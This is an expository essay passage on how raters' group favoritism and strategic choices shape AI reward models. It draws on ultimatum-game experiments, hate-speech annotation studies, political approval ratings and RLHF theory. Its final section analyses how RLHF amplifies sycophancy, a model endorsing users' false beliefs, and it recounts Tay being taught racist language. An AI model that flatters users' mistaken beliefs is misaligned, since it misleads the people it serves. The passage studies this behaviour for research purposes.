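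Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) recruited 217 people for the first experiment in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*. Participants accepted or rejected 24 offers of a share of a $10 pot. The researchers told them that half the offers came from an AI and half from another person. They also told one group that their answers would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and reminded them of this at every offer. The control group heard nothing about training. People who believed they were training an AI rejected more of the unfair offers (defined as $3 or less) than the control group did, but the two groups treated fair offers alike. The test statistics imply a difference of about d = 0.36 for unfair offers.

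That could still be self-interest, because a participant who teaches the AI to make better offers can collect them later. A second experiment, with 339 recruits, therefore added a group whose answers would train an AI that only other people would face. They behaved like the people training an AI for themselves. Compared with the control group, the drop in acceptance of unfair offers was about d = 0.69 for those training the AI for others and 0.62 for those training it for themselves, and the difference between the two was well within chance. (Both training groups also accepted somewhat fewer fair offers this time, mainly offers of $4.)

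These effects are large compared with the 0.19 for favoritism in games where nobody can repay a gift, but participants had little money at stake. They received 5 percent of their winnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer lost them about 0.6 cents on average (15 cents with a probability of 1 in 24). Treiman and colleagues point out that people often reject fewer unfair offers when more money is at stake. Someone deciding whether a chatbot should support their town's bid for a hospital may care about far more than a cent.

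Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, report the same shift across five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024). They also invited participants back for another session and told them their answers would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one the first time still rejected more unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues interpret this as a habit. If they are right, a rater's behavior may depend partly on what their previous job required.

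These results support the claim that people choose strategically when they know an AI is learning, but not the broader claim that people won't train an AI selfishly. People changed their answers when they thought the answers would shape an AI, so the training data differed from their ordinary choices. If their strategy had been to make money, the people who would never meet the AI should have behaved like the control group, and they did not.

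Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, tested the selfish strategy more strictly by reversing the AI's role. Across three experiments, some participants trained an AI that would later respond to proposals, either their own or other people's. Participants who would make the proposals themselves could have accepted low offers to earn money immediately and to train an AI that would later accept low offers from them, but they still rejected unfair offers. The researchers conclude that people training AI rely more on intuition than on calculation.

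The results have other possible explanations. Participants training an AI for strangers may have hoped that strangers were doing the same for them. In the 2023 experiments, the training groups, unlike the control group, saw a picture of a webcam beside each offer, so some participants may have rejected low offers because they felt watched. Wouter Kool, one of the researchers, told Washington University in St. Louis that participants may not have been thinking about future consequences at all.

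There is a bigger gap for group favoritism. When an AI makes fairer proposals, whoever responds to it benefits and no other person loses anything. Every participant had just spent the session as a responder, so fairness and loyalty to people in their own position would lead to the same choice. In the job-training example, the two motives lead to different choices because each place given to A is unavailable to B.

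Lauren Treiman, the lead author, warned that "other people might have different agendas". In 2016, for example, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter. Users deliberately taught it racist and antisemitic language, and the company shut it down within 16 hours. A rater who wanted to help district A could likewise exaggerate a preference for it, which makes it harder to combine ratings fairly.

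It is unclear how many raters would think about their influence in this way. *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) let some participants choose whether to contribute to AI training and whether to read how it would use their data. Most agreed to contribute without reading. These participants behaved like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who did read rejected more unfair offers. Because participants chose whether to read, the readers may have been unusually fair-minded to begin with. Either way, a minority of raters in a pool could be consciously trying to shape the AI while most are simply answering the question.

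### Passengers and pedestrians

People can endorse one rule for self-driving cars in general and want another for their own. For *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan ran six online surveys in the United States, asking what a car should do if it could save several pedestrians only by killing its passenger. In one survey, 76 percent said sacrificing one passenger would be more moral than killing ten pedestrians. People also wanted others to buy cars that would make the sacrifice, but they preferred a car for themselves that protected its passengers at all costs. They were less willing to buy a self-driving car if the law required it to sacrifice them.

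The survey respondents didn't train a car, and nobody's life depended on their answers, so the surveys test only how having a stake changes the preferences people state. Still, the same person gave different answers to "which is more moral?" and "which would you buy?" A developer who asks raters which AI response is better may get something closer to their moral judgment. Customers who rate responses to their own questions are in a position more like the buyer's, and I expect self-interest to affect their ratings more.

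Kallioinen and colleagues (2019) later varied the point of view rather than the question, showing people traffic dilemmas from different positions, including that of a pedestrian. People who saw the scene as a pedestrian preferred the car to endanger its occupants rather than them, but they didn't try to save themselves when that meant endangering other pedestrians. This looks a little like group loyalty, with pedestrians on one side and motorists on the other, although people may think that whoever chooses to ride in a car should bear its risks. The effect was weaker for self-driving cars than for human drivers. If a person's position affects the rule they choose, one possible remedy is to have them choose before they know which position they will have.

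### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies varies which social group gains from what the AI learns. Koster's players belonged to groups that lasted only as long as the game, Treiman's participants helped or harmed unidentified strangers, and people switch between being motorists and pedestrians. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have people train an AI while randomly assigning whether their own group or another benefits.

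In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), participants considered algorithms for hiring and bail decisions that appeared to favor either "marginalized" or "privileged" groups. They judged a finished system and had no part in training it. The researchers left the groups unnamed to see which ones came to mind, so they couldn't fix in advance which participants would be judging an algorithm that helped their own group.

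The missing experiment wouldn't be hard to design. Raters from two towns could choose between ways of dividing a real sum among other residents, knowing that an AI would learn from their choices and that they would receive nothing. The researchers would randomly vary which town each option favored, then train a model on the choices and see how it divided new sums. If the favoritism were as weak as in games without repayment, where the effect size was 0.19, a simple comparison of two conditions would need about 430 people in each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. The groups in Treiman's 2023 experiments had between 101 and 127 people.

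## Ratings of text and AI answers, sorted by the rater's group

Researchers who collect human ratings often ask the raters about themselves, which makes it possible to sort the ratings by group and look for favoritism. Ratings of online posts and chatbot answers are much closer to AI training data than game payoffs or skating marks are. But nobody assigns race, religion or politics at random, so two groups may differ in much more than whom they favor. The evidence in this section concerns how raters' judgments relate to their group, and doesn't show what a reward model would learn from those judgments.

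### Hate speech about the rater's own group

Hate-speech labels are suited to testing for in-group favoritism because a hateful post usually has an identifiable target. Labeling a post as hateful helps get it removed, which benefits the group it attacks. Raters who favor their own group should therefore label more posts about that group as hateful than other raters do.

In 2022 Sap and colleagues found that raters' identities and beliefs affect how toxic they consider a text. In *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025) sorted labels by the target's group as well as the rater's. They used the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, a public dataset from the University of California, Berkeley. It contains about 136,000 labels that 8,472 American crowd workers gave to 39,565 posts from Twitter, Reddit and YouTube. The workers marked each post as hateful, not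 hateful or uncertain, and reported personal details including their age, gender, race, religion and sexuality.

To test Muslim raters, for example, the researchers take the posts about Muslims and pair each Muslim rater's label with each non-Muslim rater's label for the same post. The two labels in a pair always concern one text, so differences between posts can't distort the comparison. Let $H$ be the number of pairs in which the in-group rater chose the more hateful label, $L$ the number in which that rater chose the less hateful one, and $N$ the number of all pairs. Giorgi and colleagues then calculate

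$$\text{intensity} = \frac{H-L}{H+L}, \qquad \text{prevalence} = \frac{H+L}{N}$$

Intensity, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how one-sided the disagreements are, and prevalence measures how common they are. Suppose the two raters agree in 80 of 100 pairs, the in-group rater is harsher in 15, and the other rater is harsher in 5. Intensity is then 0.5 and prevalence is 0.2. Multiplying them gives 0.1, the net share of pairs in which the in-group rater is harsher, so an intensity near 1 matters little if the groups rarely disagree.

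Of 29 in-group comparisons, 16 showed a statistically significant difference at a fairly lenient threshold (p < 0.1 after correcting for the number of tests). In-group raters saw more hate than others in 10 of the 16 and less in 6. In most comparisons, intensity was between −0.25 and 0.25, which means the harsher group gave the harsher rating in at most 62.5 percent of disagreements. Gaps stood out for transgender raters judging posts about transgender people, where disagreement was frequent and one-sided, and for seniors and Mormons judging posts about their own groups.

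Giorgi and colleagues conclude that people have a mild but not universal tendency to see more hate when the target is their own group. Even this may overstate the evidence, because a fair coin lands heads at least 10 times in 16 tosses about 23 percent of the time, and only 60 of the raters were Mormon.

The comparison also leaves out how the same raters judge posts about other groups. Older raters generally labeled more posts as hateful than younger raters did, and religious raters more than others, so the results for seniors and Mormons may partly reflect general strictness.

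The corpus comes with a partial correction. Raters answered ten questions about each comment, and *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) describes how a Rasch model, a statistical method common in educational testing, turns the answers into a single hatefulness score while estimating how lenient each rater is. This corrects for raters who are strict about everything, but not for those who are strict only when a post attacks their own group, because that requires a separate adjustment for each combination of rater and target.

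*Rating the Raters* (2026) applies such an adjustment, but to AI models that label hate speech. Llama 3.3 70B and Grok 4.1 were the most sensitive to which group a comment attacked, so a developer who replaces human raters with a model may still get labels that treat groups unevenly.

A model also can't easily imitate the biases of particular people. Giorgi and colleagues gave a small open model, SOLAR, each rater's demographic details and had it relabel the same posts. They compared labels for 1,950 combinations of rater trait and target group. The human labels differed significantly in 900 combinations and the model's in only 65. Where both were biased, the direction and strength of the model's bias were almost unrelated to the humans' (a correlation of −0.105). Larger models might do better, but simulated raters of this kind are a poor substitute for real ones in a study of favoritism.

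In other data, people outside the target group often give higher toxicity ratings than its members do. *ModelCitizens* (2025) reports this pattern for content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, and the reverse for content about Asians. For Latino, Mexican and Muslim targets, disagreements were more evenly divided. The paper suggests that outsiders overestimate the harm because Americans have become more sensitive about some of these groups. If raters simply favored their own group, in-group raters would have given the higher toxicity ratings for every group.

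Raters can also treat two groups unequally without belonging to either. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021) asked 857 American adults to rate the typical member of eight groups, including immigrants, Jews and communists. The participants then labeled 56 posts mentioning those groups for hate speech. They applied 3 percent more hate labels to posts about a group for each additional point of competence they saw in it on an eight-point scale, or about 23 percent more across the full scale. Perceived warmth made no detectable difference. A developer who records only raters' demographics would miss this bias.

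### Favoritism or better knowledge

A Muslim rater who flags a post that no other rater flags may be protecting Muslims, or may recognize an insult that the others missed. Giorgi and colleagues have no correct labels to check the ratings against, and say that some of the extra hate in-group raters see could be insight. Researchers can test for insight only with a task that has a right answer, and for favoritism only with one where special knowledge doesn't help.

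Ratings of emotion can be checked fairly well, because the person who wrote a post can say what they felt. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared raters' guesses with the writers' own reports and found that raters from the writer's group recognized the emotions slightly more accurately.

Agreement among in-group raters is weaker evidence of knowledge. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) had people label emotions in tweets with varying amounts of African American English. In-group raters tended to agree with one another more than out-group raters did, and they saw more of every emotion except disgust in tweets heavy in the dialect. Their agreement may reflect a better understanding of the tweets, but a shared bias could also produce it. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), which deals with slurs that some members of a group have reclaimed, argues that a simple contrast between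 in-group and out-group hides disagreement within communities.

The best evidence of favoritism in judging text comes from an experiment in which knowledge was of little use. In *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (2025), roughly 320 supporters and opponents of abortion rights saw equivalent comments aimed either at their own side or at the other, and chose which ones to flag. Participants flagged 65.4 percent of the abuse aimed at their own side and 53.7 percent of the abuse aimed at the other side. They also flagged 5 percent of the merely critical comments about their own side and 1 percent of those about the other. Supporters and opponents flagged at similar rates overall, and the bias didn't depend on the participant's side.

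For abusive comments, the gap is 0.49 in log-odds. The crossed measure adds the favoritism of both sides, which gives about 0.98, not far below the 1.25 in the invented job-training example. However, these groups are opponents in a bitter dispute, and laboratory groups show more favoritism when they have been competing. Raters from two neighboring districts might show much less favoritism.

Developers could ask raters to explain their labels to help separate insight from loyalty within one dataset. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) describes a study that does this. It uses posts that someone with experience of the target group would plausibly interpret differently, not just find more upsetting. Raters write at least 50 words about each label and score how relevant their own identity felt. An explanation that identifies a hidden meaning would suggest insight. If two raters describe the same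 meaning but one is stricter, loyalty becomes more plausible, although the stricter rater may just have a lower tolerance for abuse. The study deliberately uses difficult posts, so its effects will probably be larger than those in an ordinary dataset.

### Political answers from chatbots

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) sorted ratings of AI answers by the rater's own views. They asked each of 7,434 people in the United States for their position on four of 20 contested issues, such as abortion, gun control and taxes on the wealthy. For each issue, the participant then read one randomly chosen AI answer to a question based on a Reddit post, without knowing which model had written it.

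Every question had eight possible answers. Five came from different companies' models, which were not told which side to take. GPT-5.4 wrote the other three: one argued for the policy, one argued against it, and one gave each side a short paragraph of equal length. Participants rated how far they agreed with seven statements, including "I approve of this AI response" and "This AI response is fair". The researchers converted these ratings to a scale from 0 (strong disagreement) to 1 (strong agreement). The resulting dataset, PARETO, has 208,152 ratings.

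Average approval of the three written-to-order answers was as follows:

| Answer | Conservative side of the issue | Liberal side of the issue | Conservative minus liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative position | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Argues the liberal position | 0.47 | 0.75 | −0.28 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | −0.01 |

The interaction between the first two rows is 0.26 − (−0.28) = 0.54. It is nearly symmetrical, since each side scored the answer that argued its own position about 0.27 higher than the one that argued against it. That is slightly more than one step on the five-point scale, such as from "neither agree nor disagree" to "agree".

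Each side gave the balanced answer only 0.06 less than the answer that took its own side. Stray and colleagues propose to define political neutrality by this kind of result, which they call maximum equal approval. To find it, they first discard any answer that another one beats with one side without doing worse with the other. Among those left, they pick the answer with the smallest gap in approval. The balanced answer won on 12 of the 20 issues. (Community Notes, the crowd-written corrections on the social network X, also rewards approval from people who usually disagree.)

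The table can also be used to calculate how uneven a pool of raters must be for a one-sided answer to outscore the balanced one. If $p$ is the share of raters on the conservative side, the conservative answer averages $0.74p + 0.48(1-p)$ and the balanced one $0.68p + 0.69(1-p)$. The two are equal when $p$ is about 0.78. The same calculation for liberals gives 78 percent. In a pool as uneven as the 80 to 20 split between districts A and B, the majority's one-sided answer would therefore average slightly higher than the balanced one.

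Preference pairs could favor a one-sided answer sooner than ratings would. A conservative who likes both answers but slightly prefers the conservative one rates it only marginally higher, yet gives it a full vote in a direct comparison. If every conservative rater had that preference, the conservative answer would win even if conservatives were only a bare majority of raters. PARETO participants saw only one answer per issue, so the study doesn't show how often this would happen.

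On some issues, people approve less of a balanced answer, which gives both sides equal space, than of one that favors their own side. Conservatives approved of the balanced answer on abortion 26 percent less than the conservative one. On moving money from the police to social services, liberals approved of the balanced answer 14 percent less than the liberal one. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to disapproval of including the other side. One participant wrote of a balanced answer, "There is no place for school vouchers, period."

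Ratings also depend on how the question is worded. When an answer went from supporting the participant's side to being balanced, average approval fell by about 8 percent, but agreement that the answer was fair fell by no more than 2 percent. People thus considered an answer presenting only their own side about as fair as one presenting both, and each side gave its highest fairness ratings to the answer that argued its own position. The smaller drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that asking about fairness makes raters less partisan.

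### Agreement with a side and benefit to a group

PARETO measures whether people prefer answers that agree with them. It sorted participants by their position on each issue, not by party or any other group, and most participants mixed liberal and conservative positions across their four issues. Someone who opposes the death penalty and dislikes an answer defending it is expressing an opinion about punishment, and nobody in their group has to gain anything from the answer. The 0.54 is therefore evidence of a strong crossed pattern in ratings of AI answers, but it doesn't measure how much raters would favor an answer for helping people like them.

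Several of the issues have obvious beneficiaries. Canceling student loans helps people with student debt, and a higher minimum wage helps low-paid workers. Stray and colleagues included age, sex, ethnicity, student status and employment in their statistical model and found that these added almost nothing. This doesn't rule out group favoritism, because the model tests only whether, say, students give higher ratings in general, not whether they give higher ratings to answers that would help students. A new analysis could check this by comparing students and non-students who hold the same view on loan cancellation.

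Participants' comments give a rough idea of how often they considered who an answer would benefit. One disliked an answer on diversity programs because "it targeted women and not other people". An AI model classified 5 or 6 percent of the comments on strongly disliked answers as complaints about a selective focus on certain groups. Complaints about one-sidedness and oversimplification were much more common. People may not mention group loyalty, or even notice it, so the low percentage is weak evidence that it was absent.

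*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge the political slant of 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models leaned left, though Republicans perceived a stronger lean. Partisan loyalty may explain this difference in degree, but it can't easily explain why Democrats saw a slant toward their own side. The difference fits the hostile media effect, in which people with strong views tend to see even-handed coverage as biased against them.

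A later round of the research, on models available by late summer 2025, also had people rate the quality of the answers. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall reports that Republicans rated Republican-slanted answers higher than Democrats did, and Democrats rated Democratic-slanted answers higher than Republicans did. But Republicans, Democrats and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers without a slant. In PARETO, by contrast, people gave slightly higher approval to answers that took their own side.

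The two studies define an answer's side differently, which may explain why their results conflict. PARETO participants read answers that GPT-5.4 had written to support or oppose a particular policy, and the researchers knew each participant's position on it. Hall groups people by party, and a Democrat who supports the death penalty may well dislike a Democratic-slanted answer about it. His raters also scored both slant and quality. They may call an answer unslanted because they like it, which would make unslanted answers look more popular than they are.

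### Raters who contradict themselves

All these comparisons assume that a rating reflects something stable about the rater, which Ghafouri and colleagues give reasons to doubt. They found that dropping inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people score how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100, one rater gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to another version of the same request. Among pairs of prompts with equivalent meaning, 16.7 percent of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

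Inconsistent raters were also more lenient, by 13 points out of 100 on average, so a group with more of them will look more tolerant of harm. If 60 percent of one group's raters and 40 percent of another's were in the inconsistent half, the first group would appear 2.6 points more lenient for that reason alone. A study with only a few dozen raters per group could easily have such an imbalance by chance.

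Inconsistency probably doesn't account for most demographic differences in ratings, however. Ghafouri and colleagues tried to predict it from race, sex, age, education, income and politics, among other traits, and found that these explained little or none of it. (The PluriHarms analysis had only 97 raters, so it could have missed small effects.)

The flipped verdicts also don't show that the consistent raters were right. In the simulation, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote. Drawing only from the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts compared with drawing from everyone, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. Removing either half of the raters can change a close vote.

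The definition of inconsistency compares how much a person's ratings vary among prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary among randomly chosen prompts. But prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how dangerous they are, so a careful rater who distinguishes a request for safety advice from a request for instructions may look inconsistent. Removing that rater would make the data worse. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether filtering raters this way improves a reward model.

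The crossed comparison gives some protection against inconsistent raters. If they are equally lenient about every target, their leniency cancels, just as general strictness does. But careless answers still dilute the interaction, so they could make the raters look less partisan than they are. If a fifth of PARETO's participants on each side had answered without regard to what they read, the measured interaction of 0.54 would correspond to 0.54/0.8, or about 0.68, among everyone else.

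## Theory: how a reward model absorbs favoritism

The results below assume favoritism among raters and show theoretically how much of it passes from their votes to the trained policy.

### A bias term for each rater

Ferrara and colleagues extend the Bradley-Terry model by giving each rater one extra number. Let $\delta(x,y)$ equal 1 if answer $y$ to prompt $x$ benefits district A, and 0 if it doesn't. Rater $k$ then acts as if the answer's score were

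$$r(x,y) + \theta_k\,\delta(x,y)$$

where $r$ is the answer's real quality and $\theta_k$ is the rater's lean toward answers that help A, measured in log-odds. The lean is negative for someone who favors B. If both answers in a pair help A, or neither does, the bias terms cancel and the choice depends only on quality. If exactly one helps A, the rater's log-odds of choosing it shift by $\theta_k$. Ferrara and colleagues designed the term for any attribute that a developer can read off a response, such as its length or the name in its signature, and the group an answer benefits fits the same slot.

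Suppose the two answers about the job-training course are equally good, and the developer hires a new pool of raters. Of these raters, 70 percent lean by 1 toward the answer that helps A, and 30 percent lean by 1 the other way.

| Raters | Share of the pool | Lean toward A | Choose the A answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favor A | 70% | +1 | 73.1% |
| Favor B | 30% | −1 | 26.9% |
| Everyone | 100% | +0.4 on average | 59.2% |

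A reward model that gives each answer one score fits the bottom line by scoring the A answer $\ln(0.592/0.408)$, or about 0.37, higher, when the correct gap is zero. A lean of 1 is strong, roughly twice the bias of figure skating judges or of the partisans who flagged online abuse.

The learned gap is slightly below the average lean of 0.4 because the sigmoid curve flattens toward its ends, so doubling a person's lean less than doubles its effect on their votes. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that standard training treats the raters' average choice probability as the choice probability of an average rater, which is only approximately right. The error can be much larger than 0.03. Ferrara and colleagues found a log-odds of 0.70 where the average bias was 1.13, in simulated votes by 60 raters, a third of whom leaned against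 the majority.

If the two camps differ in how strongly they feel, the answer with the most votes can be the one raters favor less on average. Suppose the raters who favor B lean toward it by 3 instead of 1, perhaps because they need the course more. The average lean is now 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, toward B, but A still wins 52.6 percent of the votes because each rater gets one vote regardless of how much they care.

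Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe a chatbot for college applicants. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grants less often, which slightly benefits the majority but seriously harms the students who need the information.

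Anonymous votes don't contain enough information to correct this. A pool in which everyone leaned toward A by 0.10 would also give the A answer 52.6 percent of the votes, even though that pool favors A on average and the other favors B. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average preference from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

Opposite biases of equal size cancel when the answers are equally good, but they shrink the learned gap when one answer is better. If the A answer is better by 1 and the raters split evenly between biases of +1 and −1, it wins 69 percent of the votes and the learned gap is 0.80. With biases of +3 and −3, the gap falls to 0.20.

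### How a modest lead becomes a rule

For two answers, the formula for the best policy becomes:

$$\frac{\pi(\text{A answer})}{\pi(\text{B answer})} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{A answer})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{B answer})} \times e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$$

The table starts from even odds. Its last column repeats the calculation for raters half as biased, with leans of +0.5 and −0.5, a bias closer to what the skating and abuse-flagging studies found.

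| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | Policy gives the A answer | Same, with half the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.45 | 59% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 68% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 42 | 98% | 88% |
| 0.05 | 1,770 | 99.9% | 98% |

The policy favors the A answer far more than the vote did because that answer scores 0.37 higher every time, and nothing in the objective rewards giving the minority's answer in proportion to its votes. Only the penalty for diverging from the reference model limits this. Moving from an even split to always giving the A answer raises the average score by 0.19 and incurs a penalty of $\beta \ln 2$. At $\beta = 1$, the penalty is 0.69, far more than the gain, so the best policy stays close to an even split. At $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is only 0.07, so the best policy gives the A answer almost every time.

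In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out that with no penalty, any majority among raters, even 51 to 49, would produce a model that always gives the majority's answer. They call the near-total loss of minority preferences "preference collapse".

Xiao and colleagues also show that the policy reproduces the reward model's preference shares only if $\beta = 1$ and the reference model starts from even odds. If the reference model gave the A answer 80 percent of the time, the same gap would raise that to 85 percent at $\beta = 1$. When they sampled pairs of responses from a reference version of Llama 2, a language model from Meta, one response was usually far more probable than the other. They suspect this is partly because the responses differed in length, since a longer text has a lower probability. The odds between all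 the answers that help A and all those that help B could therefore be more even than the odds between two particular texts.

### Pooled votes as a Borda count

One pair of scores can match any vote between two answers, but with three answers, a mixed pool can produce votes that no scores fit. Suppose the raters keep their original leans of +1 and −1, and we add two answers that help neither district, one as good as the A answer and one worse by 1. The votes imply a gap of 0.37 between the A answer and the better neutral one, and a gap of 1 between the two neutral ones. Consistent scores would therefore put the A answer 1.37 above the worse neutral one, but the votes between those two imply a gap of only 1.19. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that a mix of Bradley-Terry raters doesn't itself follow a Bradley-Terry model.

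Training has to settle on some compromise, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove which order it produces. The fitted scores rank the answers by their Borda count, the average probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers an answer to the alternatives:

$$\mathrm{BC}(y) = \text{average over } y' \text{ of } P(y \text{ over } y')$$

The name comes from an old voting rule in which a candidate earns points for every rival a voter ranks lower. The proof assumes unlimited data and that every pair of answers is equally likely to come up. Shirali and colleagues show that DPO also ranks answers this way relative to the reference model, with each alternative weighted by how often it appears in the data.

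That weighting means the choice of which answers to compare can change the winner. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally large groups of raters score three answers as follows:

| | First group | Second group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Answer 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Answer 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Answer 2 has the highest average and beats answer 1 in a direct comparison, though only by 50.2 to 49.8 percent. Answer 1 wins 57 percent of the votes against answer 3, while answer 2 wins 52 percent. If answers 1 and 2 are sampled equally often, DPO favors answer 2 when answer 3 makes up 2 percent of the samples, but favors answer 1 when answer 3 makes up 4 percent, even though nobody's opinion has changed. A developer could therefore switch which group the result favors just by sampling slightly more of an answer that neither group likes best.

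The Borda count can also favor an answer that nobody feels strongly about. Shirali and colleagues imagine one group that loves long summaries, another that loves short ones, and a third that slightly prefers medium ones. The medium summary has the lowest average score but the highest Borda count, winning about 50.3 percent of its votes against either alternative. In a dispute over course places, the Borda count could similarly favor an even split that few raters strongly want. That may be reasonable, even if it doesn't maximize average satisfaction.

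Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that the Borda count can give raters a reason to misreport their preferences. An A rater who has to choose between the B answer and a useless one could vote for the useless one. This lowers the B answer's count, which helps the A answer even though it isn't in the pair.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a ranking fitted to pooled judgments still matches the average preference if differences between raters act like the same kind of random noise on every answer. In-group favoritism doesn't meet this condition, because it affects only answers that help a particular group. The ranking may still be right, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

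*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how much less the trained policy can satisfy people, on average, than the best achievable policy. It describes the single reward as the preferences of a "mythical user" invented to explain everyone's votes. If each person supplies only one comparison, some loss is unavoidable for any training method. If people choose an answer they love over one they find worthless 99.3 percent of the time, then in the worst case the best policy would satisfy people about 2.5 times as well as the trained one, whatever the method. For RLHF with a limit on how far the policy can move, the worst-case ratio can grow exponentially as people's choices follow their preferences more closely. These are extreme cases constructed for a proof, and ordinary disagreements may cause much smaller losses.

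### Shared bias and real quality

Even a record of who cast each vote can't separate shared bias from real quality, and the 70/30 example shows why. The raters who favor A choose the A answer 73 percent of the time and the raters who favor B choose it 27 percent of the time. All three of these explanations predict exactly those votes:

| A answer's real advantage | Lean of the 70 percent | Lean of the 30 percent |
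|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | −1 |
| +1 | 0 | −2 |
| −1 | +2 | 0 |

In the first row, the answers are equally good and both camps are biased. In the second, the A answer is better, the majority is fair, and the minority is strongly biased against it. In the third, the A answer is worse and only the majority is biased.

Ferrara and colleagues prove that the same ambiguity affects any set of votes under their model. A rater's log-odds of choosing the answer that helps A equal that answer's advantage in quality plus the rater's lean toward A. Adding a constant $c$ to the quality of every answer that helps A and subtracting $c$ from every rater's lean leaves the log-odds of every vote unchanged, so collecting more votes can't resolve the ambiguity.

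Their theorem also shows that the votes determine the difference between any two raters' leans if all the raters are linked, directly or through others. Two raters are directly linked when both have judged the same pair of answers and exactly one of those answers helps A. The difference in leans is 2 in every row of the table. It is the interaction $f_A + f_B$ from the crossed comparison of raters and beneficiaries, which is why that comparison can recover only the sum.

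The unknown constant has a large effect on the trained model, because counting an extra $c$ as quality multiplies the policy's odds of giving the A answer by $e^{c/\beta}$, or about 22,000 when $c = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$. If the first row is true, the developer should want a policy that treats the two answers alike, but if the second is true, a policy trained on the real quality would give the A answer almost every time.

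The developer therefore needs evidence from outside the votes. Ferrara and colleagues suggest that a few judgments by raters known to be unbiased would be enough. In the example, such a rater would choose the A answer 50, 73 or 27 percent of the time, depending on which row is true. But it is hard to establish that anyone is unbiased. Someone from a third district might qualify in a dispute between A and B, but it is harder to think of a neutral rater when an answer concerns men and women, or humans and other animals.

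### Sycophancy as a parallel case

Researchers have worked out the same kind of amplification in more detail for sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's mistaken belief. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proves a formula for the change in any behavior during training. Let $g$ equal 1 if an answer shows the behavior and 0 if it doesn't. In the notation used here, the behavior's share of the policy's answers changes by

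$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big(g,\, e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

where both the covariance and the average are over the reference model's answers. Sycophancy grows if agreeable answers tend to have high values of $e^{r/\beta}$, and shrinks if they tend to have low ones. The theorem applies equally well to favoritism if $g$ marks the answers that help A. With even starting odds, a gap of 0.37 and $\beta = 1$, the formula gives 0.113/1.227, or 0.092, which is the rise from 50 to 59 percent.

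The formula is more useful when there are many answers on each side, because a few very high scores can then outweigh the average. Suppose half the reference model's answers help B and all score 0. Of the half that help A, 95 percent score −0.1 and 5 percent score 1. Their average is −0.045, so comparing the averages would suggest a slight bias toward B. At $\beta = 1$, the policy does shift very slightly toward B. At $\beta = 0.1$, however, it helps A 99.9 percent of the time, because training concentrates on the few answers that score 1.

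To trace the learned reward back to the raters, the paper takes all pairs in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it, and averages the raters' log-odds of choosing the agreeable answer. If one set of Bradley-Terry scores fits the raters' votes, the learned reward favors agreement on average exactly when this average is positive. When the raters are divided, no single set of scores fits their votes, as the example with three answers showed. The result then holds only if the raters' average preference is strong enough to outweigh the reward model's errors in fitting their votes.

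The researchers checked the prediction with public reward models. For each question containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on questions where the reward favored agreement and less sycophantic on the others. This supports the claim that the reward affects the model's behavior, but it doesn't show that the raters' own beliefs caused the reward to favor agreement.

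One conjecture is that sycophancy is worse when people rate answers to their own prompts. Any rater may prefer agreement because it sounds supportive, but people who wrote the prompt have another reason to prefer it, because they hold the belief behind the prompt.

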